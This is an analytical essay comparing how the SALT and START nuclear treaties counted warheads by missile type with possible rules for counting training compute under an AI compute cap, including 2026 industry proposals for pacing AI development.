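# Arms treaty counting rules as a model for counting computing power under an AI cap

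## Why treaties count by rule, and why a compute cap raises the same question

A counting rule is a treaty provision that sets how much each weapon adds to a limited total. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, needed such rules because their agreements on strategic nuclear arms (long-range weapons that could strike the other's homeland) limited objects that the other side could not easily see. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each country 6,000 warheads, each small enough to fit in a garage. The two governments agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and bomber, multiplied it by the number of missiles or bombers of that type, and treated the total as the size of the force, regardless of how many warheads each missile actually carried.

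Some researchers propose a cap on the computing power that companies or countries may use to build AI models. Checking compliance would pose a similar difficulty. An outsider can find a data centre and, with some cooperation, might count its chips, but cannot see what the chips did.

### What a satellite can and cannot see

Strategic warheads travel on ballistic missiles, which fly like rockets, on cruise missiles, which fly like aeroplanes, or in bombs dropped from aircraft. A launcher is the silo, large vehicle or submarine tube that holds and fires a ballistic missile. After its engines burn out, a ballistic missile releases one or more reentry vehicles, heat-shielded cones that each carry one warhead down through the atmosphere. If a missile carries several that can each be aimed at a different target, they are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. A heavy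 bomber is a long-range aircraft that a treaty counts as a strategic weapon carrier. It may drop bombs or fire air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), and the treaties single out nuclear ALCMs with a range above 600 km.

As long as every missile carried a single warhead, a count of silos was also a count of warheads. MIRVs broke that link.

A silo is about as easy to count as any military object, because it takes a long time to dig and stays where it is. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) draws on work by the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to contrast silo-based forces, which leave large, fixed and recognisable infrastructure, with a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Submarine tubes can also be counted, since their hatches are visible when the boat is in port. Mobile launchers are harder to count, so governments added rules to help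 satellites observe them. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes bans on jamming satellites and on draping nets over mobile missiles, and duties to open roofs so that satellites could see the missiles inside.

None of this helps with counting warheads. The reentry vehicles sit under a cover at the tip of the missile, and the missile sits in its silo or tube, so a missile with one warhead looks the same from orbit as a missile with ten. When a country test-fires a missile, the other side can track the flight by radar and count the objects the missile releases. That shows how many warheads missiles of that type can carry, but not how many any particular deployed missile does carry. States' own remote sensors (national technical means, in treaty language) can therefore supply the number of launchers and the maximum load of each type, but not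 the number of warheads deployed, which is what a warhead limit restricts.

### Three ways to fill a limited total

In a hypothetical case, a treaty allows 60 warheads and a force has ten missiles in ten silos. Each missile can carry ten warheads but carries four.

One way to get the total is to measure every item. Inspectors go to all ten silos, have the covers removed and count the reentry vehicles. They find 40, which is correct that day. But the owner could add warheads the following week, so the inspectors would have to keep coming back or leave sensors on every missile. None of the strategic treaties between Washington and Moscow worked this way.

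Another is to accept the owner's declaration and check a sample of it. Suppose the owner declares four warheads on each of ten missiles, 40 in all, and the inspectors pick two silos at short notice. If three of the missiles actually carry ten warheads each, the true total is 58, and two random visits have a 53% chance of hitting at least one of the three. If the owner has cheated on all ten, one visit is enough. Sampling therefore catches large frauds more reliably than small ones, which is roughly what a worried government would want. The declaration is useful even before anyone checks it. Baker notes that a state which must report figures site by site has to tell much more detailed lies, and that a single inspection can expose one of them, while a false national total could stand until somebody knew most of the country's missile sites.

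The remaining way is to count each missile as an agreed number of warheads, set by its type. Both governments know that missiles of this type can carry ten warheads, so each one counts as ten, and the force counts as 100. Nobody has to look under a cover to get that figure. The other side needs only the number of silos and the type of missile in them, and satellites supply most of that. Ten is the attributed number, 100 is the force's total of accountable warheads, and the difference between 100 and 40 is an overcount.

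The counting method determines how many missiles the owner may have. With a limit of 60 and an actual count, the owner may keep all ten missiles and build five more, since fifteen missiles with four warheads each carry exactly 60. With an attributed number of ten, the owner may keep only six missiles, which can never carry more than 60 warheads however they are loaded. The fifteen could carry 150, and an owner with spare warheads in storage could reach that total without building another missile. Arms controllers call a fast rise of this sort breakout. Setting the attributed number at the maximum load prevents breakout by loading, but capacity the owner may never use then counts against the limit.

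The real numbers were close to the invented ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The New START Treaty*, a fact sheet from April 2010, put the American force of 2009 at 5,916 warheads under START's counting rules and at 2,202 under the method that the United States used for a later treaty, which counted only warheads loaded and ready for launch. Part of the gap came from submarine missiles that could carry up to twelve warheads but carried four on average, and part from 100 empty silos that START still counted because the United States had not destroyed them. For Russia the two figures were 3,897 and 2,504, a much smaller gap, because Russia had fewer missiles and bombers and so less room to add warheads. Negotiators on both sides knew that a rule that counted unused capacity weighed more heavily on the United States, and that one that ignored it gave the United States the larger reserve.

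### The treaties in order

Six agreements make up the sequence. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the interim agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) on 26 May 1972. It entered into force that October and froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. The US Senate never approved it and it never entered into force, although both governments said for some years that they would respect its limits. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) on 31 July 1991. It was in force from 5 December 1994 until it expired on 5 December 2009. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. It would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions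 Treaty (SORT) on 24 May 2002. It entered into force on 1 June 2003 and set a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, but it did not define which warheads counted and had no verification of its own. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. It replaced SORT when it entered into force on 5 February 2011, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

Unlike the other treaties, SORT had no agreed counting rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that Russia rejected the American way of counting and gave no count of its own. This did limited harm while START I was in force, because START I's declarations and inspections gave each side a fair picture of the other's launchers. A cap on AI computing would have no older treaty to make up for such a gap.

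### What a compute cap would limit

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. To train an AI model, a developer runs data through it repeatedly and adjusts its internal numbers after each pass. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. A compute cap is a legal limit on computing. It might apply to the FLOP used to train any one model, or to the computing capacity that one site, company or country may operate. Published proposals differ on both the unit and the level of the cap.

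The case for limiting compute, rather than data or ideas, is that compute is physical. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists several properties that make compute useful for controlling AI: the most advanced models require it, large amounts of it are detectable, governments can deny people access to it, and it comes in countable units. The supply is also concentrated. The Board says one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

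That it comes in countable units is true of the chips and much less true of the work they do. A developer's training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves over the period. A site with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, would do 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at full speed. Chips never keep up full speed for that long, because they wait for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, the site does about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knows the number of chips, their type and the dates can work out the larger figure, but the smaller one depends on what happened inside the site, much as the number four depended on what was inside the silo.

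Even the smaller figure is too high if part of the site was doing other work. The same chips can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. Daley lists what a monitor might have to ask for to confirm that a declared training run stayed under a threshold: chip inventories, the way the chips are connected, utilization, network traffic, and the training workload itself. Each of these reveals something, and the monitor might learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which buildings serve its intelligence agencies, and how a leading company organises the process it most wants to keep secret. Warhead inspectors also learn secrets, but fewer of them.

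Data centres pose a further problem because a computing operation ends in a fraction of a second and leaves only whatever record the operator kept, whereas a warhead is still on its missile when the inspector arrives. Checking last month's compute is therefore more like auditing accounts than counting objects, and the inspector has to consider whether the operator kept a second, false set of records.

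Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separate verification into checking that declared uses of compute are what the owner claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For declared uses, they describe security features inside the chips that would log activity, devices that would intercept data passing between chips, and power meters and similar sensors whose readings should match the declared work. They expect that evaders could get round all of these until much more research and testing is done. A power meter in particular shows that chips are busy but not what they are computing. The UN board found that experts disagreed widely on whether verification built into hardware could work between rival states. Optimists thought it would take tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach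 production at scale, while pessimists thought it impossible.

So a negotiator who wants a compute cap before the meters are ready has some reason to look at what missile negotiators did when they could not see the warheads under a missile's cover.

### The calls of autumn 2026

The question matters now because people who run AI companies have begun to ask for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He then outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

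Most of these calls do not limit compute, so they need no rule for counting it. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety measures, while Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the compute used for AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve and some objections to basing a limit on loss.

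One proposal from these months, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), contains a rule for counting compute. Each company would log every job by chip type and GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), convert the hours into a common unit such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publish the totals and conversion ratios. An outside auditor would check the result. The limit would apply to the share of compute used to make models more capable, which drops from 66% to 20% in the paper's illustration.

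This mixes the methods above. The hours are an actual count, which the owner declares and an auditor checks. The conversion ratio is an attributed number, so an hour on a given type of chip adds the same amount to the total whether the chip was busy or mostly idle. Deciding which jobs belong in the total is harder. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) observe that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They deliberately prefer counting some harmless work to missing work that speeds up AI progress. START's negotiators made a similar choice when they agreed to count warheads that were not there.

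No published plan appears to go as far as assigning a whole data centre or a finished model an agreed amount of computing power according to its type, as START I assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads. Applying the method to them means extrapolating from the treaties, so it matters how the treaties' counting rules worked and where they went wrong.

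## SALT: every missile of a type tested with several warheads counts as carrying them

### SALT I froze the launchers

The Interim Agreement of 1972 limited what satellites could count most easily. It froze the number of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km, and limited the launch tubes for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), each side checked compliance by satellite, without inspectors on the ground, and agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring. In *The START Proposal*, a paper for the US Congress, Lowenthal (1982) attributed the choice to count launchers partly to what the two governments could monitor.

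The freeze did not cover bombers, mobile land-based missiles or warheads. The United States had a thousand silos for its Minuteman missiles, enough for a thousand warheads if each missile carried one. The newer Minuteman III carried three. After the US Air Force put it into 550 silos, the thousand missiles carried 2,100 warheads (550 × 3, plus 450). *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) puts the whole American ICBM force at about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s.

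The Soviet Union had larger missiles and so more to gain from the omission. SALT I froze launchers for "heavy" ICBMs at 308, but the two sides never agreed on what made a missile heavy. They did agree not to enlarge silos by more than 15%, without settling whether that meant one dimension or all of them. The Soviet Union then replaced the SS-11, a light missile, with the much bulkier SS-19, which could carry six warheads and fitted into the old silos, some of them dug a little deeper. The United States had unilaterally stated that it would consider any missile "significantly" bigger than the existing light ones heavy, but it never defined "significantly", and Moscow rejected the statement. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975) for 5 March, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger concluded that the SS-19 was legal. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger pointed out that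 the United States would break its own statement if it built a similar missile, while the Soviet Union could not break a statement it had never accepted.

The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office describes the result as a real threat to the Minuteman force from missiles that complied with SALT I. The next agreement therefore had to limit warheads in some way. In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on two ceilings that would be the same for both sides: 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, and 1,320 "MIRV systems" among them, according to an official account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Applying the lower ceiling required a way to tell which missiles had MIRVs (negotiators called these missiles "MIRVed").

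### From one test flight to every silo of the type

SALT II addressed the problem in Article II(5), but the article only defines launchers of MIRVed missiles as launchers of the types developed and tested for launching them. Most of the rule is in the agreed statements and common understandings that both presidents signed alongside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) gives the article and these texts.

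The Soviet Union tested its largest missile, the SS-18, with a single warhead on some flights and as many as ten on others. Once one flight carried two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, the SS-18 became a MIRVed type, and no number of single-warhead flights could change that. Any silo that contained or launched an SS-18 then counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles. So did every other silo of that type, whatever it held at the time, even the single-warhead version. All of these silos went into the total except those used for tests and training.

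The rule depended on precise definitions. Reentry vehicles are independently targetable if, after separation from the booster, a dispensing mechanism or the vehicles themselves can steer them to separate aim points on unrelated paths. This excluded older missiles whose several warheads all fell around one target. The treaty also had to define a "type", since a country could otherwise present a MIRVed missile as a new model with no record of tests with several warheads. For ICBMs, a change of more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw weight (roughly, the weight of the payload a missile can deliver) made a missile a new type, as did a change in the number of stages or the kind of fuel. Each country could test and deploy only one new type, which had to be light.

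The treaty also set when a launcher began and stopped counting. A silo under conversion began to count when the purpose of the work first became clear, and a converted submarine when it next went to sea. Under Article VI(6), every launcher stayed in the total until its owner dismantled it, destroyed it, or followed another procedure that both sides had agreed on. Launchers in reserve or under repair still counted.

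The treaty required that, among launchers built or substantially altered after it took effect, those for MIRVed missiles look different on the outside from those for other missiles. The same rule applied to submarines. This made the owner responsible for making the types distinguishable, which it could do through design, and a country that kept its launchers identical would have to accept a higher count.

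### Five ceilings and a freeze

Article III allowed each side a total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981. Under Article V, no more than 1,320 of these could be launchers of MIRVed missiles or bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Of those 1,320, no more than 1,200 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles, and of those 1,200, no more than 820 could be launchers of MIRVed ICBMs.

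The two lower figures came from bargaining in September 1977. The United States wanted no more than 800 MIRVed ICBMs. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 22 September records that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered 820 if Washington dropped the question of heavy missiles and counted each bomber with cruise missiles as one MIRVed unit. President Jimmy Carter proposed 1,200 for MIRVed missiles of both kinds, and Gromyko proposed 1,250. Carter said the difference of fifty mattered because the gap between 1,200 and 1,320 left room for 120 bombers with cruise missiles, which the United States could use to offset the Soviet lead in heavy missiles.

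None of the five ceilings is a number of warheads. A Minuteman III with three warheads and an SS-18 with ten each took up one place under the 1,320. SALT II attributed a category to each missile, "MIRVed" or not, where START I would later attribute a number, so a total of accountable warheads did not exist. Lowenthal describes the rule, which Lowenthal calls "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed", as a presumption that each missile carried the most warheads it had flown with. The treaty did record those maximum figures, but it used them for a separate purpose. Article IV barred either side from testing or deploying an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than that type had already carried on a test:

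| Missile | Owner | Most reentry vehicles on a test flight |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (ICBM) | United States | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 (SLBM) | United States | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (SLBM) | United States | 7 |
| RS-16, or SS-17 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 4 |
| RS-18, or SS-19 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 6 |
| RS-20, or SS-18 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 10 |
| RSM-50, or SS-N-18 (SLBM) | Soviet Union | 7 |

The limit for submarine missiles was looser. Neither side could put more than fourteen warheads on one, which was the most that any had carried. The one new type of ICBM permitted could carry up to ten.

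The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three, and it promised not to test or deploy it with more than three while the treaty lasted. Lowenthal doubted that either side could accept such a promise once forces became smaller and cheating more tempting.

Together, the freeze and the ceilings implied an upper bound on warheads, but a high one. If the Soviet Union had filled its 820 places with 308 SS-18s at ten warheads and 512 SS-19s at six, it could have had 6,152 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs. The 550 American Minuteman IIIs carried 1,650. Each missile took up one place however many warheads it carried, so each side had reason to fill its places with the largest loads available, and the country with the bigger missiles could do this better. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance conceded part of the point to senators in November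 1977. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), he welcomed the first separate limit on MIRVed ICBMs but said the agreement would probably not stop the Soviet Union from eventually becoming able to attack the Minuteman silos.

A cap on computing power could class data centres by type, as SALT II did with missiles. If any data centre of a given design had hosted a very large training run, regulators would class every data centre of that design as a training site, and they would limit how many such sites a country could have. They would not have to estimate anybody's FLOP. But as with the SS-18, a site ten times the size of another would count the same towards the limit.

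### Why one test and not five

Declassified papers from the Ford presidency show how American officials developed the rule. Ford met the National Security Council on 29 January 1975, two days before the talks were due to resume in Geneva. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, presented the work of the Verification Panel, an interagency committee. The panel had classed possible rules for counting MIRVs as highly desirable, desirable but of lower priority, or more trouble than they were worth. It had also concluded that even the most elaborate rules would not cover every problem that might arise by the mid-1980s. The delegation was therefore to describe the problems to the Soviets first and ask for suggestions.

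The first item on the list was the definition of a MIRVed missile, and the issue was how many MIRV tests a country could carry out before the type had to count. A full development programme needed 15 to 20 flights, but the panel objected to permitting five MIRV tests because of the "bus", the part of the missile that manoeuvres after the engines burn out and releases the warheads one at a time. A country could fly a missile with a bus twenty times, releasing one warhead on fifteen flights and several on the other five. It would then have a fully developed MIRV while staying within a limit of five MIRV tests. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count flights on which the bus released a single warhead as MIRV tests, and the two sides would then have to agree on what a bus had done high above the test range. If one test was enough to make the type count, they could avoid that dispute.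 The panel added that the strict rule would not disadvantage an honest country, because a country that planned a single-warhead missile had no reason to fly it with several.

Kissinger came to this view reluctantly. He had first thought that more tests could be allowed, and he warned Ford that the United States might have to retreat to five. When Ford asked whether a failed test would count, Kissinger answered that a single test would count.

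The rule could put an honest country at a disadvantage, and the SS-18 was an example. The Soviet Union had developed two versions of the missile, one with a single warhead and one with several, and apparently meant to deploy both. American officials knew this but saw no way to tell which version a silo held, so they decided to count all SS-18s as MIRVed and leave it to Moscow to propose something better.

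A single test settled whether a missile type counted as MIRVed, but the later freeze on the number of warheads per type depended on how many releases had been practised with each missile. SALT II therefore limited the number of "procedures for releasing or for dispensing" on a test flight and counted a release manoeuvre even if no warhead left the bus. The treaty also banned lighter reentry vehicles on existing ICBMs, since a country could otherwise prepare to fit more of them into the same payload.

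Another rule on the first list kept launchers in the count once they had entered it. The panel imagined that towards the end of the ten-year agreement, the Soviet Union might be near the 1,320 ceiling and want more MIRVed missiles at sea. It might announce that some silos now held single-warhead missiles, deduct them from the count, and use the freed places for submarine missiles. Satellites could not confirm the change, and the Soviet Union could reverse it later. The panel saw no way to permit such a swap unless the silos were dismantled or destroyed. Schlesinger wanted softer wording that stressed procedures agreed by both sides, because the United States might one day want to make the same move without destroying its silos. Article VI(6) is compatible with both views.

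For submarines, the panel proposed counting every tube on every boat of a class as soon as one boat carried MIRVed missiles. The Soviet Delta class had 420 tubes, and American officials doubted that the Soviets trusted their submarine missiles enough to put MIRVs in every tube. The officials were ready to phase the count in at 200 tubes a year, or to fall back on counting only a lengthened version of the boat.

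The panel's last group contained rules that would have made monitoring easier but that the United States did not want to live under. One would have counted every silo large enough for a new MIRVed missile. It would have covered a Soviet missile designed to fit old SS-11 silos, but it would also have counted existing American silos, because any new American missile would fit them. A ban on moving test ranges would have helped American monitors but might have hampered American tests. The panel saw little need for a rule on Soviet missiles with clustered warheads, because a secret upgrade seemed very unlikely. It also set aside a rule for mobile launchers. Moscow was developing a MIRVed intermediate-range missile that might share a launcher with the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, which would make the two indistinguishable. The 1979 treaty instead banned the Soviet Union from producing, testing or deploying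 the SS-16.

American officials tested each candidate rule against the Soviet force and then against their own, and they readily accepted rules that restricted only the other side. Kissinger joked about this at the meeting. Carl Duckett, a senior CIA official, also pointed out that the ceilings were so high that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat, and Kissinger concluded that this ought to make strict rules easier to obtain.

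Moscow first responded in March 1975 that existing national technical means were adequate and no counting rules were necessary. By July it had shifted, and Kissinger (1975), in *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*, told Ford that the Soviets would count missiles tested with both single and multiple warheads as MIRVed when they deployed them. At that meeting William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said this would remove a major ambiguity in monitoring the 1,320 limit.

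### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

Even with agreement on the missiles, the two sides disputed which silos held them, mainly at two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. An American intelligence estimate of Soviet forces on 1 October 1972, published by The Black Vault, counted 120 SS-11 launchers in the two areas and said they might be meant for targets in Europe. Four years later the fields had 180 launchers, all of which looked like silos for the SS-19. In *SALT MIRV Verification*, a memorandum to Kissinger from late September 1976, Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained that some held SS-19s and others still held SS-11s, but that there was no hard evidence on the proportions. The memorandum also reported that Soviet negotiators in Geneva had said they could count every SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launcher elsewhere as MIRVed. They wanted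 to treat these two fields as a special case and said that more of the 180 silos held single-warhead missiles than MIRVed ones.

A year later Gromyko gave way in a conversation with Carter. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from late September 1977 records Gromyko's complaint that the Americans had contrived the issue. He said that launchers for MIRVed missiles had visible features that American satellites could pick out, but that the Soviet Union would nevertheless count all the launchers in both areas under the limit of 820. Gromyko called the decision painful and tied it to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on MIRVs for heavy missiles.

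American records do not confirm that the features were visible, and Iklé's memorandum suggests they were not. Even if Gromyko was right, features that only the Soviet side could interpret would not have helped the Americans count. A common understanding attached to Article II(5) of SALT II names the two areas and includes all their ICBM launchers in the MIRV ceilings. If the Soviet account of the mix was accurate, silos without MIRVed missiles took up more than 90 of the 820 places allowed, about a ninth.

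### Malmstrom

The United States had a look-alike problem too. In January 1975 the Air Force was about to put Minuteman IIIs into 50 of the 200 Minuteman silos at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The other 150 would keep the single-warhead Minuteman II. Other bases already had 500 Minuteman IIIs, so these 50 would complete the planned force of 550.

One of the Verification Panel's lower-priority rules would have counted every launcher in a missile complex as MIRVed if any launcher there was. This would have helped monitoring, because satellites could see the support buildings that MIRVed missiles needed, and a mixed field was the easiest place to hide a few extra MIRVed missiles. But at Malmstrom, the rule would have counted 200 missiles as MIRVed when only 50 were. According to an estimate in the Kissinger papers, this would have pushed the United States over the 1,320 ceiling by 1981,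 as new Trident submarines arrived, and forced it to retire other MIRVed missiles.

Ford's advisers considered a delay, which would cost about $3 million for the four or five months that the talks might take. Moving the 50 missiles to another base would cost about half a billion dollars, because much of the work at Malmstrom was complete. The advisers also considered grouping the missiles in a separate part of the field with their own support building. Schlesinger and the Deputy Defense Secretary, William Clements, were willing to let Soviet inspectors look into the remaining silos, but General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about what they might learn from the electronics, and Kissinger was sure that Moscow would refuse. Clements also suggested installing the missiles and removing them later if necessary. Ford objected that the panel's own rule made this impossible,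 since a silo that had once held a MIRVed missile would still count. He leaned towards waiting at least six weeks to learn the Soviet position.

Kissinger feared that the Soviets could overcount by far more than 150. Minuteman II and Minuteman III silos looked the same from outside, so a Soviet negotiator could apply the American argument about the SS-18 to every Minuteman field and count a thousand missiles as carrying several warheads. Kissinger expected Moscow to complain, accept 550 in the end, and demand a concession elsewhere in the bargain. In March 1975 the Soviet position was that satellites were already good enough for verification. Kissinger told the National Security Council that this suited Washington in one respect, because it implied that Moscow would not press the Americans on telling the two Minutemen apart.

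SALT II contains no American counterpart to the clause on Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Counting the 450 Minuteman II silos as MIRVed would have brought the American total to a thousand and broken the ceiling of 820 at once, yet Vance told senators in November 1977 that American programmes could go forward as planned. The Minuteman II silos must therefore have been treated as a different type, although they looked the same from above. The two sides thus applied the rule strictly to the 180 Soviet silos and leniently to the American ones. Each side had some grounds for its position, but the difference probably came from bargaining, since appearance alone does not explain it.

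### What the rule cost and what satellites could check

The type rule was a greater burden on the Soviet Union than on the United States. Besides the silos at the two Ukrainian fields, the Soviet Union had to count as MIRVed some SS-18s that carried a single warhead, and Lowenthal lists 58 of them in 1982. It also had more weapons than the overall ceiling allowed, and Vance estimated that it would have to dismantle about 300 missiles and bombers. The United States gave up the freedom to fit seven warheads to the Minuteman III and accepted that a silo, once MIRVed, would continue to count as MIRVed. It had few missile types with both single-warhead and multiple-warhead versions, so the rule seldom counted warheads it did not have.

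In return, each government could check the MIRV ceilings with equipment it already had. Radar tracking of test flights showed which missile types had flown with MIRVs. Harold Brown, Carter's Defense Secretary, told the Senate that a new missile needed 20 to 30 test flights before its owner could rely on it, so a secret MIRV programme would have to go undetected through many tests. Satellite photographs showed which silos had changed. Analysts then matched silo types to missile types and counted, without anyone having to enter a missile field.

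The type rule left some gaps. Carter pointed out to Gromyko that a country could test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with MIRVs it had already perfected on another missile. A rule based on flight tests would miss that, which gave Carter a reason to want a ban on all new ICBMs. Soviet engineers could also hide what a missile did in flight from the United States by encrypting its telemetry, the measurements a missile sends to the ground. In 1975 American officials had decided not to raise encryption in Geneva, because explaining why it mattered would have revealed how much they could intercept. SALT II later banned encryption that impeded verification, but each side had to judge for itself whether the other had violated the ban before raising a complaint.

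The treaty also counted launchers rather than missiles. Gas pushed the SS-17 and SS-18 out of their silos before their engines lit, which left the silos largely undamaged, and crews might then load another missile. The treaty banned rapid reloading systems and the storage of surplus missiles at launch sites. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that this was not enough and that counting launchers instead of missiles almost invited breakout. It cited a Soviet exercise in which crews moved reloading equipment to as many as forty SS-18 silos.

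Because SALT II was not ratified, neither government had to defend the rule in a formal dispute, though according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both kept to the treaty's terms until 1986. In May 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed limiting each side to 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 missiles. Verifying the warhead limit required an assumed number of warheads for each type of missile, and the obvious source was the SALT II list of the most warheads tested on each type. Lowenthal calculated that the 320 Poseidon missiles on American submarines, which carried nine or ten warheads each, would count as 4,480 warheads at fourteen apiece, nearly the whole allowance.

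## START I: an agreed number of warheads for each missile type

START I assigned each type of ballistic missile a number of warheads and limited the total. SALT II had counted an SS-18 and a Minuteman III alike, but START I counted the SS-18 as ten warheads and the Minuteman III as three. The negotiators could draw on the SALT II record of the most reentry vehicles each type had carried on a test flight. The numbers they agreed on differ from that record for several missiles, mostly in favour of the United States.

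### From launchers to 6,000 warheads

The *START Treaty*, as published by the U.S. State Department, gave each side seven years from entry into force to reduce to 6,000 warheads on no more than 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The interim warhead limits were 9,150 after three years and 7,950 after five. Of the final 6,000, at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, including at most 1,100 on mobile ICBMs and 1,540 on heavy ICBMs, a category that contained only the Soviet SS-18. The treaty also limited the combined throw-weight of each side's missiles to 3,600 tonnes.

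The treaty calls the object on the missile a reentry vehicle. A "warhead" is a unit of account, not a physical object, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US government's commentary. A side could therefore be at the limit of 6,000 warheads with fewer than 6,000 reentry vehicles on its missiles. It could also be at the limit with more than 6,000 weapons in all, because bombers counted as fewer warheads than the number of weapons they could carry.

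The count starts from launchers. Article III treats every deployed silo, mobile launcher and submarine tube as holding one missile, even if a crew has removed the missile. A missile moved from its silo to a workshop on the same base still counts as being in the silo, so it isn't counted twice. A new silo enters the count when workers finish digging and pouring concrete, or twelve months after they break ground, whichever comes first. A submarine's tubes enter the count when the boat first goes into the water.

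An agreed database, the Memorandum of Understanding, lists the type of missile in each launcher. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the Memorandum gives the number, location and type of each side's launchers and the technical characteristics of the missiles. The two governments exchanged it before they signed the treaty and agreed to update it every six months. It also lists the number of warheads for each missile type, so anyone with the database can multiply the number of missiles of each type by that figure and add up the total.

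The table below does this for 1 September 1990, the date of the figures in the signed data base. The number per missile comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1992), and the warhead totals come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces*. Dividing each total by the number per missile gives the number of launchers.

| Missile | Owner and basing | Warheads per missile | Launchers | Accountable warheads |
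|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II | US, land | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Minuteman III | US, land | 3 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Peacekeeper (MX) | US, land | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Poseidon | US, sea | 10 | 192 | 1,920 |
| Trident I | US, sea | 8 | 384 | 3,072 |
| Trident II | US, sea | 8 | 96 | 768 |
| SS-11 | Soviet, land | 1 | 326 | 326 |
| SS-13 | Soviet, land | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| SS-17 | Soviet, land | 4 | 47 | 188 |
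| SS-18 | Soviet, land | 10 | 308 | 3,080 |
| SS-19 | Soviet, land | 6 | 300 | 1,800 |
| SS-24 | Soviet, land | 10 | 89 | 890 |
| SS-25 | Soviet, land | 1 | 288 | 288 |
| SS-N-6 | Soviet, sea | 1 | 192 | 192 |
| SS-N-8 | Soviet, sea | 1 | 280 | 280 |
| SS-N-18 | Soviet, sea | 3 | 224 | 672 |
| SS-N-20 | Soviet, sea | 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| SS-N-23 | Soviet, sea | 4 | 112 | 448 |

The American missiles add up to 8,210 warheads and the Soviet ones to 9,416, including 12 for the SS-N-17, a submarine missile that the Soviet Union took out of service before the signing. With bombers, the totals were 10,563 and 10,271, so each side had to cut a little over 40% to reach 6,000.

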